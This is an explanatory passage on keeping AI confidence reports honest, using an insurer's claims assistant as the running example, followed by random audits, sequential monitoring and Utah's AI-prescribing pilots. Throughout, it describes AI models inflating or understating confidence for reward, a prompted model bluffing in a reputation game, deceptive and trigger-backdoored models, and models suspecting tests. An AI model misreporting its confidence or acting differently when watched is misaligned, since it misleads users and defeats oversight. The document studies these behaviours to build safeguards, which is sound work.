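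so any larger bonus makes inflation pay. This is only about 4% of the penalty for a wrong answer at 88% confidence. In general, for an estimate $p$ below the threshold $t$, inflation pays when $p > t - \sqrt{b}$. A bonus of 0.01 affects estimates above 78%, and a bonus of 0.25 affects everything above 38%.

Suppose the insurer has already corrected the assistant's overconfidence, so that its honest reports are 90%, 75% and 50%. A bonus above 0.0169 is enough to make the assistant report the 3,000 weekly claims at 75% as above the threshold. Acting on those claims costs the insurer 12.50 each instead of 6, or 19,500 more a week. The assistant is penalized least if it exaggerates only as much as necessary, so an unusual number of reports just above the threshold is a warning sign.

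If inaccurate reports carry no penalty, the assistant can report the same high number for every claim. An insurer that believes the number acts on every answer and pays 92,500 a week. An insurer that has learned to distrust it knows only that 81.5% of the answers are right. That is below the 0.88 threshold for acting, so it defers everything and pays 60,000. It would have paid 54,000 with honest reports, because they would have helped it tell which answers to act on.

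Economists call messages *cheap talk* when sending them takes no effort and brings no direct penalty, and nobody can verify them. Crawford and Sobel showed in 1982 that such messages carry less information as the interests of sender and receiver diverge, until the receiver is better off ignoring them.

### Cancelling the stake

A decision maker who knows the forecaster's stake in a decision can offset it. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) describes a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park if rain is unlikely and in a banquet hall if it is likely. The town's weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner. The mayor can pay the forecaster a proper score minus whatever the forecaster gains from the mayor's decision. The deduction cancels the gain, so the forecast affects the forecaster's total reward only through the proper score. Boutilier proves that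 every payment rule that makes honesty optimal in this setting has this form.

The insurer would have to deduct the bonus each time it uses the assistant's answer, which requires knowing how large the bonus is. If the insurer deducts 0.05 and the bonus is worth 0.06, the assistant keeps the remaining 0.01 and still gains by inflating estimates between 78% and 88%. If the bonus is worth only 0.04, the assistant loses 0.01 whenever the insurer uses its answer, so it gains by reporting just under 88% when its estimate is between 88% and 98%. Boutilier shows that if the decision maker knows each of the expert's possible gains to within $\delta$, the expert can gain at most $2\delta$ by misreporting.

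These misreports also do limited harm because they occur near the threshold, where the insurer has little to lose. Acting on a claim at 78% costs 11 instead of 6. Quadrupling the weight of the Brier penalty would halve the affected range, but too high a weight creates the incentive for deliberate mistakes that Tan and colleagues found. Boutilier notes that keeping the threshold secret reduces the incentive to misreport but doesn't remove it, since the expert may guess roughly where the threshold is.

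### Outcomes that nobody sees

The scoring itself can give the assistant a reason to inflate its confidence, even without any bonus. Suppose the insurer learns the right decision only on claims that an adjuster reviews, and applies the Brier penalty only to those. If the assistant honestly reports 75%, the claim goes to an adjuster and the expected penalty is 0.1875. If it reports 88% instead, nobody checks the claim and there is no penalty.

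Othman and Sandholm identified this problem in 2010 for decision makers who ask what each possible action would lead to, choose one, and see only its outcome. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The company pays experts for improving on the current forecast, which gives solar a 2/3 chance of profit and wind 2/5. The last expert, who has no interest in either kind of energy, agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. If the expert reports this honestly, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because the wind forecast hasn't changed. If the expert instead claims that wind is certain to lose money, the company chooses solar, and the expert can expect to earn 2/9 for improving the solar forecast. The payment rule therefore rewards the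 expert for a lie that leads the company to the worse choice.

Chen and colleagues prove that when several experts contribute to a forecast, honest reporting is strictly the best strategy only if every action has some chance of being taken. For a single expert, there are exceptions, but only for a negligible set of forecasts. An action's chance of being taken can be tiny, as long as the payment is proportionally larger when the decision maker takes an unlikely action. They compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam paper. Students will prepare evenly only if any question may be marked and the questions least likely to be marked count for more.

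The insurer's problem is easier because the right decision on a claim doesn't depend on who makes it. The insurer can act on the assistant's answers, check a random 5% of those claims, and multiply the usual penalty by 20 for the ones it checks. The expected penalty is then the same as if it had checked them all. But a single checked answer that was wrong at 95% confidence would incur a penalty of about 18, which makes the training signal very noisy.

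*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) raises the same concern about predictions from AI models. Asking a model what would follow from each possible action stops its prediction from changing the outcome of any given action, but the model can still influence which action people take. Chen and colleagues also consider asking a single expert to recommend an action, with payments set so that the expert profits most by recommending the one the decision maker prefers. This requires no random choices, but the insurer would get a recommendation instead of a number, and that recommendation would suit only one set of costs.

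### The Confidence Game

These remedies assume that the overseer controls the reward. A customer of a commercial model may control only whether to use it, so the main restraint on the model's reports is its reputation. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) analyses this situation over two rounds.

In each round, a user has a task worth 1. She can do it herself at a cost of 0.50 and always succeed, or pay an AI agent 0.10 to try. The agent keeps the fee even if it fails. So delegating is worthwhile when the agent's chance of success is above 60%. That chance is 85% on easy tasks and 15% on hard ones. The agent knows which kind it faces and reports "high" or "low" confidence.

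The user doesn't know whether the agent is honest or strategic. An honest agent reports the truth, and a strategic one reports whatever maximizes its fees. The user also doesn't know whether the agent is able, meaning 80% of its tasks are easy, or less able, meaning only 20% are. She updates her beliefs about both after each report, but she has to delegate a task to learn whether the agent would have succeeded at it.

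In the last round, a strategic agent has no reputation left to protect. If a high report wins the fee and a low one doesn't, it always reports high. Suppose the user thinks honesty and ability are each equally likely to be present or absent. Of 100 tasks, she expects 50 to be easy, all with high reports. Of the 50 hard tasks, 25 belong to strategic agents and also get high reports. The chance of success after a high report is then

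$$\frac{50 \times 0.85 + 25 \times 0.15}{75} \approx 62\%,$$

just enough for her to delegate. If she thought only 30% of agents were honest, the figure would be 56%, and she would never delegate.

Honest reporting is not an equilibrium in the first round either. If the user expected every agent to be honest, she would blame bad luck for a failure after a high report, since even easy tasks fail 15% of the time. A false high report would then earn the agent the fee without hurting its reputation, so a strategic agent would stop being honest.

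A strategic agent bluffs when it reports high on a hard task. How often it does so depends on how much trust it could lose and how much it values the current fee relative to the next one. The table covers users who never delegate after a low report but would delegate after a high one even if every strategic agent always reported high.

| User's trust after delegating | Strategic agent's reports on hard tasks |
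|---|---|
| Survives a failure | Always high |
| Survives a success but not a failure | Always high if the current fee has more than 46% of the weight, otherwise sometimes high |
| Lost whatever the outcome | Always high if the current fee has more than 50% of the weight, otherwise sometimes high |

A bluff wins the current fee, with weight $\delta$, but has an 85% chance of failing and losing the next fee, with weight $1-\delta$. Bluffing is therefore worthwhile when $\delta > 0.85\,(1-\delta)$, which gives the 46% threshold, $\delta > 0.46$. Below that threshold, the agent still can't stop bluffing entirely, because the user would then go back to excusing failures as bad luck. In the usual form of this equilibrium, it bluffs just often enough that one failure leaves her unsure whether to trust it again.

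Strategic agents may also under-report. An agent that expects to fail can protect its reputation by avoiding the task, because the user then sees no outcome. Reporting low on an easy task helps an agent only if the user considers a low report at least as good a sign as a high one. Honest agents report high on every easy task, so strategic agents can reverse the meaning of the reports only if they outnumber the honest ones. Under-reporting can therefore occur in equilibrium only if the user thinks fewer than half of agents are honest, and it always occurs together with bluffing on some hard tasks.

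#### A language model in the agent's role

Arghal and colleagues then put gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in the position of the strategic agent. They told it its true chance of success on each task, so a false report could not come from poor self-knowledge. Across 100 combinations of user beliefs and fee weights, the model reported high confidence on 56% of hard tasks and 98% of easy ones. The table compares its bluffing on hard tasks with the theory for two of the three levels of trust:

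| Weight on current fee | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust survives a failure: model | 55% | 64% | 58% | 75% |
| Trust survives a failure: theory | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| A failure ends trust: model | 57% | 59% | 53% | 69% |
| A failure ends trust: theory | 57% | 57% | 57% | 100% |

The model usually bluffed less than the theory predicts because it underestimated its payoffs, not because it was honest. Before each report, it had to state the payoffs it expected. When those payoffs favoured one report, it chose that report 95% of the time. But when the user was certain to delegate after a high report, the model put the chance at only 68% on average. It also expected less than half of the next fee when its reputation was safe. A model with more accurate expectations would have bluffed more.

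In a second experiment, the model answered multiple-choice mathematics questions and estimated its chance of being right. It answered each question twice, once in response to an ordinary request and once as a strategic agent in the game.

| | Ordinary request | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 82.2% | 85.8% |
| Share right | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| Gap between confidence and accuracy | 0.096 | 0.192 |
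| Average confidence when right minus when wrong | 0.285 | 0.139 |
| Share right among answers given at 90% or more | 86.8% | 74.0% |

The gap doubled, but nearly two-thirds of the increase came from lower accuracy rather than higher confidence. Arghal and colleagues could not determine why accuracy fell, and neither shortening the prompt nor lifting the limit on output length removed the drop. The loss of discrimination is a clearer sign of strategic reporting. In the game, 56% of reports were exactly 100%, so confidence was much less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

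A user who took the first experiment's reports at face value would lose an estimated 68% of the gains that an honest agent would have brought. Even a user who knew exactly how the agent behaved could not recover 71% of that loss, because the reports no longer carry the necessary information. The 68% figure depends heavily on the assumption that strategic agents always report high in the second round, where about two-thirds of the loss occurs.

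### An assigned role and ordinary training

The main objection to these experiments is that the researchers gave the model its incentive. They told it in the prompt that it was strategic, that its reports need not match the truth, and that it should maximize its fees. The results show that a model can work out when to bluff and will do so in that role, but not that an insurer's assistant would adopt such a goal by itself. The study used only one model, and its bluffing rate ranged from 56% to 86% depending on how the researchers phrased the request.

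Ordinary training can nonetheless reward overstatement. Arghal and colleagues cite earlier studies in which training on human feedback made models manipulative, deceptive or sycophantic. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare pairs of deceptive answers. In 78% of comparisons, participants said they would be more likely to follow the answer that the model claimed it could defend more firmly. If raters in training share this preference, they will reward firmness whether or not the answer is right. Tan and colleagues found that rewarding accuracy alone also tends to produce overconfident models.

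Models can also deceive without being told to. Asad and colleagues gave three open-weight models scenarios with conflicting incentives and simply asked for an answer. Another model read their reasoning and answers and classified 11% to 57% of the responses as deceptive on one benchmark and 8% to 27% on another. The benchmarks were designed to put models under pressure, so these rates don't describe everyday use.

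This evidence makes it likely that ordinary models face some upward pressure on confidence, but it gives no reason to expect them to bluff on 56% of hard claims. The insurer also needs to know whether the pressure produces a constant bias or one that varies with the stakes. If training has made the assistant ten points too confident everywhere, the calibration set will show it and recalibration can correct it. But if the assistant exaggerates only when its report affects a reward, a test without that reward will miss the problem.

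### Calibration without knowledge

Passing a calibration test doesn't prove that a forecaster is honest, or even that it knows anything about what it forecasts. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) describes a forecaster playing against an adversary that controls the weather. If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, the adversary can always make its forecasts miscalibrated by causing rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%. But if the forecaster chooses its forecasts partly at random, it can become calibrated in the long run on any sequence of weather, without knowing any meteorology.

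Foster and Vohra's *Calibration* (2011) sketches a proof that some random forecasting strategy is almost calibrated against every possible sequence. If the forecaster knew the probabilities behind Nature's choices, it could report them, rounded to the nearest percentage point, and would be almost calibrated. The minimax theorem of game theory implies that the forecaster can guarantee the same result without this knowledge by randomizing.

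The same review presents a more general result by Sandroni. If a test gives its verdict after a finite number of forecasts, and a forecaster who knows the true probabilities has at least a 95% chance of passing, then a forecaster who knows nothing can also pass with at least 95% probability. Keeping the test secret doesn't help, because a secret test is equivalent to a random choice among known ones.

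These strategies require feedback on each outcome before the next forecast. A model that answers a fixed set of test questions without feedback can't use them, so the results matter most for systems that keep learning from outcomes while in use. For those systems, *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2023) recommends judging expertise by the Brier score, which depends on discrimination as well as calibration.

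### When the test rewards hedging

A forecaster who knows the true probabilities may still have a reason to misreport them if someone is measuring calibration. Gokul, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, give an example with three equal periods, say of 100 days each. Rain has a 50% chance each day in the first period, never falls in the second, and falls every day in the third. The forecaster knows this and honestly reports 50%, then 0%, then 100%. If it happens to rain on 54 of the first 100 days, the expected calibration error is 0.013. The forecaster can reduce it to exactly zero by also reporting 50% on eight days when they know it won't rain, because it then rains on 54 of the 108 days with that forecast.

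A calibration measure is *truthful* if reporting the true probabilities minimizes the expected error. Haghtalab and colleagues (2024), in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, began the systematic study of this property and found that no existing measure combined it with the other properties a good measure needs. Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, explain that a forecaster can lower its expected error by misreporting under U-calibration, which takes the worst result over all proper scoring rules, even though honest reporting gives the best expected score under each rule alone.

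*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) gives an exact solution to the problem when the forecaster has to submit all its forecasts before seeing any outcomes. Gokul and colleagues prove that when outcomes arrive one at a time, no measure can be exactly truthful and also reliably separate calibrated from miscalibrated forecasts.

The reason is a rare coincidence. Suppose the chance of rain is 50% on each of 20 days and 100% on each of the next 20. About once in a million times, the first 20 days will all be dry. The honest record then contains 20 forecasts of 50% without any rain, followed by 20 forecasts of 100%. If a forecaster says 50% every day instead, it rains on exactly half of the 40 days, as forecast. Any measure that rewards apparent calibration, using only the record and ignoring the order of the days, will give the false forecasts a better score. Gokul and colleagues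 extend the argument to measures that consider the order.

Because the coincidence is so rare, a modified calibration measure can make the incentive to misreport negligible. It ignores calibration errors small enough to be chance and adds a small squared-error penalty, as in the Brier score. The best strategy then has an expected error only slightly below an honest forecaster's, and the relative difference shrinks almost exponentially as the number of forecasts grows. An insurer that retrains its assistant on measured calibration should use such a measure or the Brier score itself, although neither cancels a bonus that the assistant earns elsewhere.

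### Calibration under test

A model may also report its confidence differently when it suspects a test. Some recent models have said during safety evaluations that they suspected they were being tested. They may not have acted on that suspicion, and a set of old insurance claims may look more like ordinary work than a safety evaluation does. But if suspicion does affect a model's confidence reports, calibration measured in a test may not carry over to use. The insurer could not detect this distribution shift by comparing the claims themselves, but it can reduce the risk by measuring calibration on claims from normal operation, with the same prompts and settings.

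### Safeguards

The most direct safeguard is to remove the stake. If the insurer pays its supplier for each claim the assistant handles alone, the supplier gains from a more confident assistant. The insurer can remove that incentive by paying the same for every claim the assistant assesses, including those it defers. Developers can likewise keep answer rates and user engagement out of training rewards. Stakes that nobody intended, such as raters' preference for firm answers, would remain. Boutilier's deduction can't cancel these unless someone can estimate their size.

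Penalizing miscalibration discourages exaggeration even when the model still has a stake in the outcome. Guo and Shmaya (2021) study a sender who faces such a penalty. But the penalty constrains only averages. If the assistant reports 88% on a group of claims and gets 88% of them right, it is calibrated, even if the group includes claims with a 75% chance of being right, which the insurer should defer. At worst, this mixing could cancel the 6,000 a week that the assistant saves compared with reviewing every claim, with no miscalibration to penalize. The insurer therefore also has to monitor discrimination, which is how well the reports separate right answers from wrong ones.

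Researchers can also test whether a stake affects a model's reports by comparing reports made with and without it, as Arghal and colleagues did with their mathematics questions. They should compare more than average confidence, because in the game it rose by only 3.5 points while accuracy among the most confident answers fell by 12.8 points. A difference between the two conditions is good evidence of a problem, but finding none is weaker evidence that there is no problem, because testers can vary only the stakes they know about, and the model may assume something is at stake even when a request states no reward. Researchers also need to check the reports made without stakes against outcomes, since the model was already overconfident in ordinary requests.

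The remaining safeguard is to check the stated confidence against another signal, such as agreement among repeated answers or a probe on the model's internal activity. Asad and colleagues tested a version that needs only the model's text. For each answer, they asked the model to rate how likely the answer was to be true and, separately, how firmly it could defend the answer. When an answer was deceptive, the model often reported that it could defend the answer but that the answer was probably false. Low truth ratings separated deceptive answers from others with an AUROC of up to 0.99 when the prompt asked for falsehoods and up to 0.89 when it didn't. The ratings for deceptive answers stayed low when the researchers showed the model its answer again in a new conversation, without the original instructions.

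This is another reason to ask for the confidence in a separate request, without mentioning how the insurer will use the answer. But training can also change the confidence a model reports. Asad and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained to answer falsely whenever a message contained a harmless-looking trigger, such as an informal greeting. Some of these models rated their false answers as very likely to be true, which made the check much less useful. Detectors based on internal activity or token probabilities have a similar weakness. Asad and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Cooney and colleagues in which these detectors became much less accurate when the lying came from training instead of a prompt. To catch false answers that pass all these checks, the insurer has to establish the right decision on a random sample of the claims its assistant handles.

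## Writing the guarantee down and auditing it

A random sample of claims can reveal a broken promise only if someone wrote the promise down beforehand. Suppose the insurer now defers every claim with missing documents, and its supplier has delivered a better version of the assistant. Each week the new version reports 95% confidence on 5,000 claims with complete documents. It got 100 wrong, or 4%, in a labelled random sample of 2,500 such claims. The Clopper–Pearson upper limit is 4.7%, so the insurer can certify a risk of at most 5%.

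### The clauses

| Clause | The insurer's entry |
|---|---|
| Event | The recommendation to pay or refuse matches the decision an adjuster reaches from the full file without seeing it. A second adjuster rechecks disagreements. |
| Cases | Motor and household claims with complete documents. Adjusters decide all others. |
| Model and settings | Model version, prompt, numerical precision, temperature, reasoning effort, and the wording and order of the options |
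| Guarantee | Of the claims handled at a reported confidence of 95%, at most 5% are wrong. |
| Assurance | The certification procedure approves an unsafe threshold in at most 5% of calibration samples. |
| Evidence | 2,500 handled claims drawn at random in the past two months, 100 of them wrong |
| Expiry | After 12 months, or as soon as the model, its settings or the policy terms change, or the weekly audit raises an alarm |
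| On lapse | Adjusters decide every claim until the insurer has issued a new certificate. |

The insurer would break even at a risk of 12%, so it could have promised a looser limit. The tighter limit gives the insurer time to react before the assistant starts losing money. It also leaves some room for groups of claims with more errors than average.

The lapse clause is expensive if the alarm is false. When 4% of its answers are wrong, the assistant costs 2 per claim and an adjuster costs 6, so deferring 5,000 claims costs an extra 20,000 a week. If the error rate has risen to 20%, deferring them saves 20,000 a week. Raising the confidence threshold would cost less, but it works only if answers with higher confidence are still more accurate, and this assistant never reports more than 95%. The insurer also needs enough adjusters to take on 5,000 extra claims a week, or its managers will be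 tempted to ignore the alarm.

Real agreements contain similar clauses. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) allows Nolla Health to prescribe acne treatments using AI. The agreement runs for 12 months and covers only the services in the company's proposal, and all parties must sign any change to that proposal. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, if a severe adverse event occurs, the company must report it within 24 hours, stop issuing prescriptions autonomously and return to physician review of every case.

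### Who sets the threshold

The supplier of a model usually doesn't know its customers' costs and may gain when they defer less. The supplier should therefore state how accurate the model is at each confidence level, and someone else should choose the level at which the model acts.

In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) asked 136 US clinicians with prescribing authority about AI systems that prescribe without a physician approving each decision. Of these clinicians, 67.4% would not permit such prescribing unless the system used calibrated confidence to pass low-confidence cases to a clinician. They also rated safety on a five-point scale, where 3 meant "about the same" as a system that never escalates. Systems with calibrated escalation averaged 3.71 and those with uncalibrated escalation averaged 2.06, so the clinicians apparently considered uncalibrated escalation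 less safe than no escalation.

The respondents did not agree on who should set the threshold. Regulators, independent clinical boards and multi-stakeholder bodies received a combined 59.5% of the answers, and AI companies received 5.3%. Most respondents worked in one university-associated hospital system, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. Requiring calibrated escalation also does not mean accepting AI prescribing once that escalation is in place. At most 5% supported unsupervised AI for new prescriptions, and 23.5% supported it for refills of low-risk drugs for patients without complex conditions.

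The survey also suggests that a contract should specify what the reviewer sees when the model defers. If the evidence did not clearly favour one drug, 71.0% of the clinicians wanted a summary of the competing options. If the patient was unlike those in the training data, only 36.9% wanted one, and 46.9% preferred to see the clinical data without any recommendation.

The insurer pays for its own mistakes, so it can reasonably choose its own threshold. But its figure of 50 per wrong decision may leave out what a wrongly refused customer loses. When other people bear much of the harm, the case for an outside body setting a minimum is stronger. In Utah's pilot programs, for example, companies may propose safety benchmarks, but the state office and the profession's regulator must approve them.

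### Checking claims at random

Adjusters' decisions on deferred claims show little about the claims the assistant handles. For those, the insurer mostly hears from customers who complain.

Suppose the assistant gets 250 of its 5,000 weekly claims wrong, refusing 100 valid claims and paying 150 invalid ones. Half of the wrongly refused customers complain, and nobody complains about a payment. The insurer sees 50 errors and estimates a risk of 1%, but the true risk is 5%. If wrongful payments then rise from 150 to 400, the true risk doubles to 10%, but the insurer's estimate stays at 1%.

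Extra checks on suspicious or important claims cause the opposite bias. Suppose the insurer reviews all 500 of the largest claims and finds 50 errors. It also reviews a random one in 50 of the other 4,500, or 90 claims, and finds 4 errors. Pooling the reviews gives 54 errors in 590, or 9.2%, which is far too high because large claims make up most of the reviews but only a tenth of the handled claims.

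The remedy is to weight each reviewed claim by the inverse of its chance of review. Let $N$ be the number of handled claims, $\pi_i$ the probability that the insurer reviews claim $i$, and $e_i$ equal to 1 if the assistant got it wrong and 0 if not. The estimated risk is

$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\ \text{reviewed}} \frac{e_i}{\pi_i} = \frac{50 \times 1 + 4 \times 50}{5{,}000} = 5\%.$$

Each error found among the ordinary claims counts as 50, because the insurer had a one-in-50 chance of finding it. The estimate is correct on average, whatever the reason for reviewing some claims more often. But it is noisy, with a standard error of about two percentage points. One more error among the 90 random reviews would raise it by one point.

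The method requires every handled claim to have a known chance of review above zero. A program should therefore draw the sample before anyone reads the files, and the adjusters have to review every file it selects. If they skip the ten hardest of the 90 files, and two of the four errors are among those ten, the estimate falls to 3.25%.

Random checks cost more for some decisions than for others. An adjuster can work out the right decision on a claim no matter who made the original one, but a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. To find out, it would have to lend to a random few of the applicants it would normally refuse.

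### Looking every week

The insurer wants to know soon if the risk rises from the promised 5% to 10%. For a single test, it is enough to check 170 random cases and raise an alarm if 14 or more are errors. The chance of an alarm is 4.7% if the risk is still 5%, and about 81% if it has risen to 10%.

Repeating that test every week would make it useless. With a 4.7% chance of a false alarm each week, the chance of at least one in a year is

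$$1 - 0.953^{52} \approx 92\%.$$

Retesting the running total each week as new checks come in would also produce too many false alarms, because each look at the data is another chance for a run of bad luck to cross the alarm threshold. A *sequential test* limits the chance of a false alarm across all looks combined. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) recommends two tools with this property for monitoring AI systems, *e-processes* and *confidence sequences*. Both stay valid however often someone looks and whatever their reason for stopping.

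An e-process can be understood as a series of bets against the contract, the approach that *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) takes. For the insurer it works as follows:

1. Start with a stake of 1.
2. After each random check, multiply the stake by 2 if the assistant was wrong and by 0.947 if it was right.
3. Raise an alarm when the stake reaches 20.

The multipliers compare how likely each result is at a risk of 10% and at 5%. An error is twice as likely ($0.10/0.05$), and a right answer slightly less likely ($0.90/0.95$). If the risk is exactly 5%, the average multiplier is

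$$0.05 \times 2 + 0.95 \times \frac{0.90}{0.95} = 1,$$

so the bets are fair, and if the risk is lower, they lose money on average. A gambler who starts with 1 and makes only fair or losing bets, without borrowing, has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20. This result, known as Ville's inequality, limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% over any number of checks. If the risk is 10% from the start, the stake reaches 20 after about 160 checks on average.

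If the assistant starts out well, the simple version is very slow to detect a later increase in risk. At a true risk of 4%, the stake typically shrinks to about $3 \times 10^{-11}$ after 1,000 checks. If the risk then jumped to 10%, the stake would need more than 1,000 further checks just to get back to 1. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026), a paper on monitoring credit-risk models, uses a standard solution, restarts. The insurer can start a new stake of 1 every week and keep all the earlier ones running. Over a one-year contract this makes 52 tests, so each needs a limit of $52 \times 20 = 1{,}040$ to keep the total chance of a false alarm at 5%.

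Suppose the insurer checks 130 claims a week and, after the risk rises, finds 13 errors each week. The stake that started in the week of the change grows to 15 after one week and 215 after two, and passes 1,040 during the third. Detection takes about 350 checks on average, more than twice as many as with the single test, but this method works no matter when the change happens.

A weekly number of checks can now be chosen by cost. A rise from 5% to 10% adds 250 wrong decisions a week, which cost 12,500. Suppose such a rise happens once a year, the insurer can repair the cause as soon as the alarm sounds, and a check costs 5 like any other review:

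| Random checks a week | Cost of checks per year | Average weeks to alarm | Loss before alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13,000 | 7 | 87,500 | 100,500 |
| 130 | 33,800 | 2.7 | 33,700 | 67,500 |
| 350 | 91,000 | 1 | 12,500 | 103,500 |

Checking about 130 claims a week, or 2.6% of those the assistant handles, is the cheapest choice. If adjusters take four weeks to finish a check, the alarm comes four weeks later and the loss grows by 50,000. Warning signs that don't require labels can shorten the wait by prompting extra checks.

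A confidence sequence gives a range for the average risk since the start of the contract and updates it after every check. With a chosen probability, all of these ranges contain the true average at the time of their check. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a method by Podkopaev and Ramdas that raises an alarm when the lower end of the range exceeds the upper limit on the original risk by more than a set tolerance. The chance of a false alarm is at most the sum of the two limits' error probabilities. Managers may find a range easier to interpret than a stake, but the long-run average responds slowly. After 40 weeks at 4% and ten at 10%, the average is only 5.2%.

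### Staged release in Utah

A new system has no record to monitor, so its overseers can start by reviewing everything and review less as evidence accumulates. Nolla Health's pilot, which began in October 2026, does this in three stages, which ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) reports as the company described them. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription. In the next stage, with up to 500 patients, the AI prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involved an escalation or a side effect. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third, but the state's own page matches the company's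 description, with weekly reviews and monthly samples.

The last column of the table gives the error rate at which there is a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, calculated the same way as for an error-free certificate. The calculation assumes one prescription per patient and reviewers who recognise every error. The volume in the third stage is also an assumption.

| Stage | Prescriptions reviewed | Error rate likely to show up |
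|---|---|---|
| Approval before issue | 100 | 3.0% |
| Review after issue | 500 | 0.6% |
| 10% sample of 1,000 a month | 100 a month | 3.0% in a month, 0.25% in a year |

A dangerous error that affects one prescription in 1,000 would have only a 39% chance of appearing in 500 reviews. Utah limits this risk mainly by allowing the AI to prescribe only low-risk topical treatments and by using fixed rules to exclude minors, pregnant patients and severe cases. These exclusions don't depend on the AI's confidence, so they still work when its confidence is wrong.

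To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. With 100 prescriptions, the agreement test allows five disagreements. A system with a true disagreement rate of 7% would pass 29% of the time, and one with a rate of 10% would pass about 6% of the time. With 25 disagreements in 500 prescriptions, the upper limit on the true rate is 6.9%, so the second stage provides much stronger evidence. However, physicians who see the AI's recommendation may be drawn towards it, so their agreement does not prove that it is right.

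In the third stage, the state should estimate the error rate from the random 10% alone, or weight the cases as the insurer does. Cases with escalations and side effects are more likely to contain errors, so adding them unweighted would overstate the AI's error rate.

Utah's earlier pilot, for renewing existing prescriptions, has larger stages. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) provides for approval before issue for the first 250 patients, review afterward for the next 1,000, and monthly samples of 5–10% after that. By the same calculation, the first two stages would probably reveal errors that occur at rates as low as 1.2% and 0.3%, respectively. The state has since tightened the first stage by requiring 250 prescriptions in each group of medications before that group can advance,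 so a good record on common drugs can't be used to advance rarer ones.

The early results show why such a stage is useful. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that over the first five months the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. Nolla's 95% requirement would have kept this system in its first stage. The sample was small, and the company's own physicians reviewed the recommendations.

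### What the law requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to declare each system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Article 14 requires them to design the system so that people can oversee it, override its output and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Neither article requires a calibrated confidence for each answer. The rules for most high-risk uses were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay until December 2027 at the latest for the uses the Act lists. That list includes pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance but not the handling of motor or household claims, so the insurer's assistant would probably fall outside these rules.

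In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that performs a medical function. LaRocco and colleagues review its recent guidance, which is not legally binding. In a January 2025 draft on AI-enabled devices, the FDA assumes that the devices ["rely on the human to interpret the AI outputs"]. It asks for overall accuracy and results for subgroups but, according to LaRocco and colleagues, does not require calibrated confidence for individual predictions. In January 2026 guidance, the FDA distinguished more clearly between decision-support software that counts as a medical device and software that doesn't, and placed autonomous systems under its regulation. At the time of the review, it had not cleared any autonomous prescribing service.

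Utah's agreements relax only state rules. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that it is unclear whether Nolla's system is a medical device under federal law and, if so, whether it needed FDA review before the pilot started. A bill in Congress, H.R. 238, would allow AI to qualify as a prescriber if the state authorises it and the FDA has approved it.

Utah is also drafting permanent rules for its 2027 legislative session. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), the state published draft language on 24 November 2026, which has no bill number yet. The draft defines meaningful review as a licensed provider's evaluation of "the specific output for the specific individual" before that output reaches the patient. By this definition, only the first stage of Nolla's pilot includes meaningful review. The audits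 in the later stages can show how often the AI is wrong, but they come too late to stop a particular prescription.
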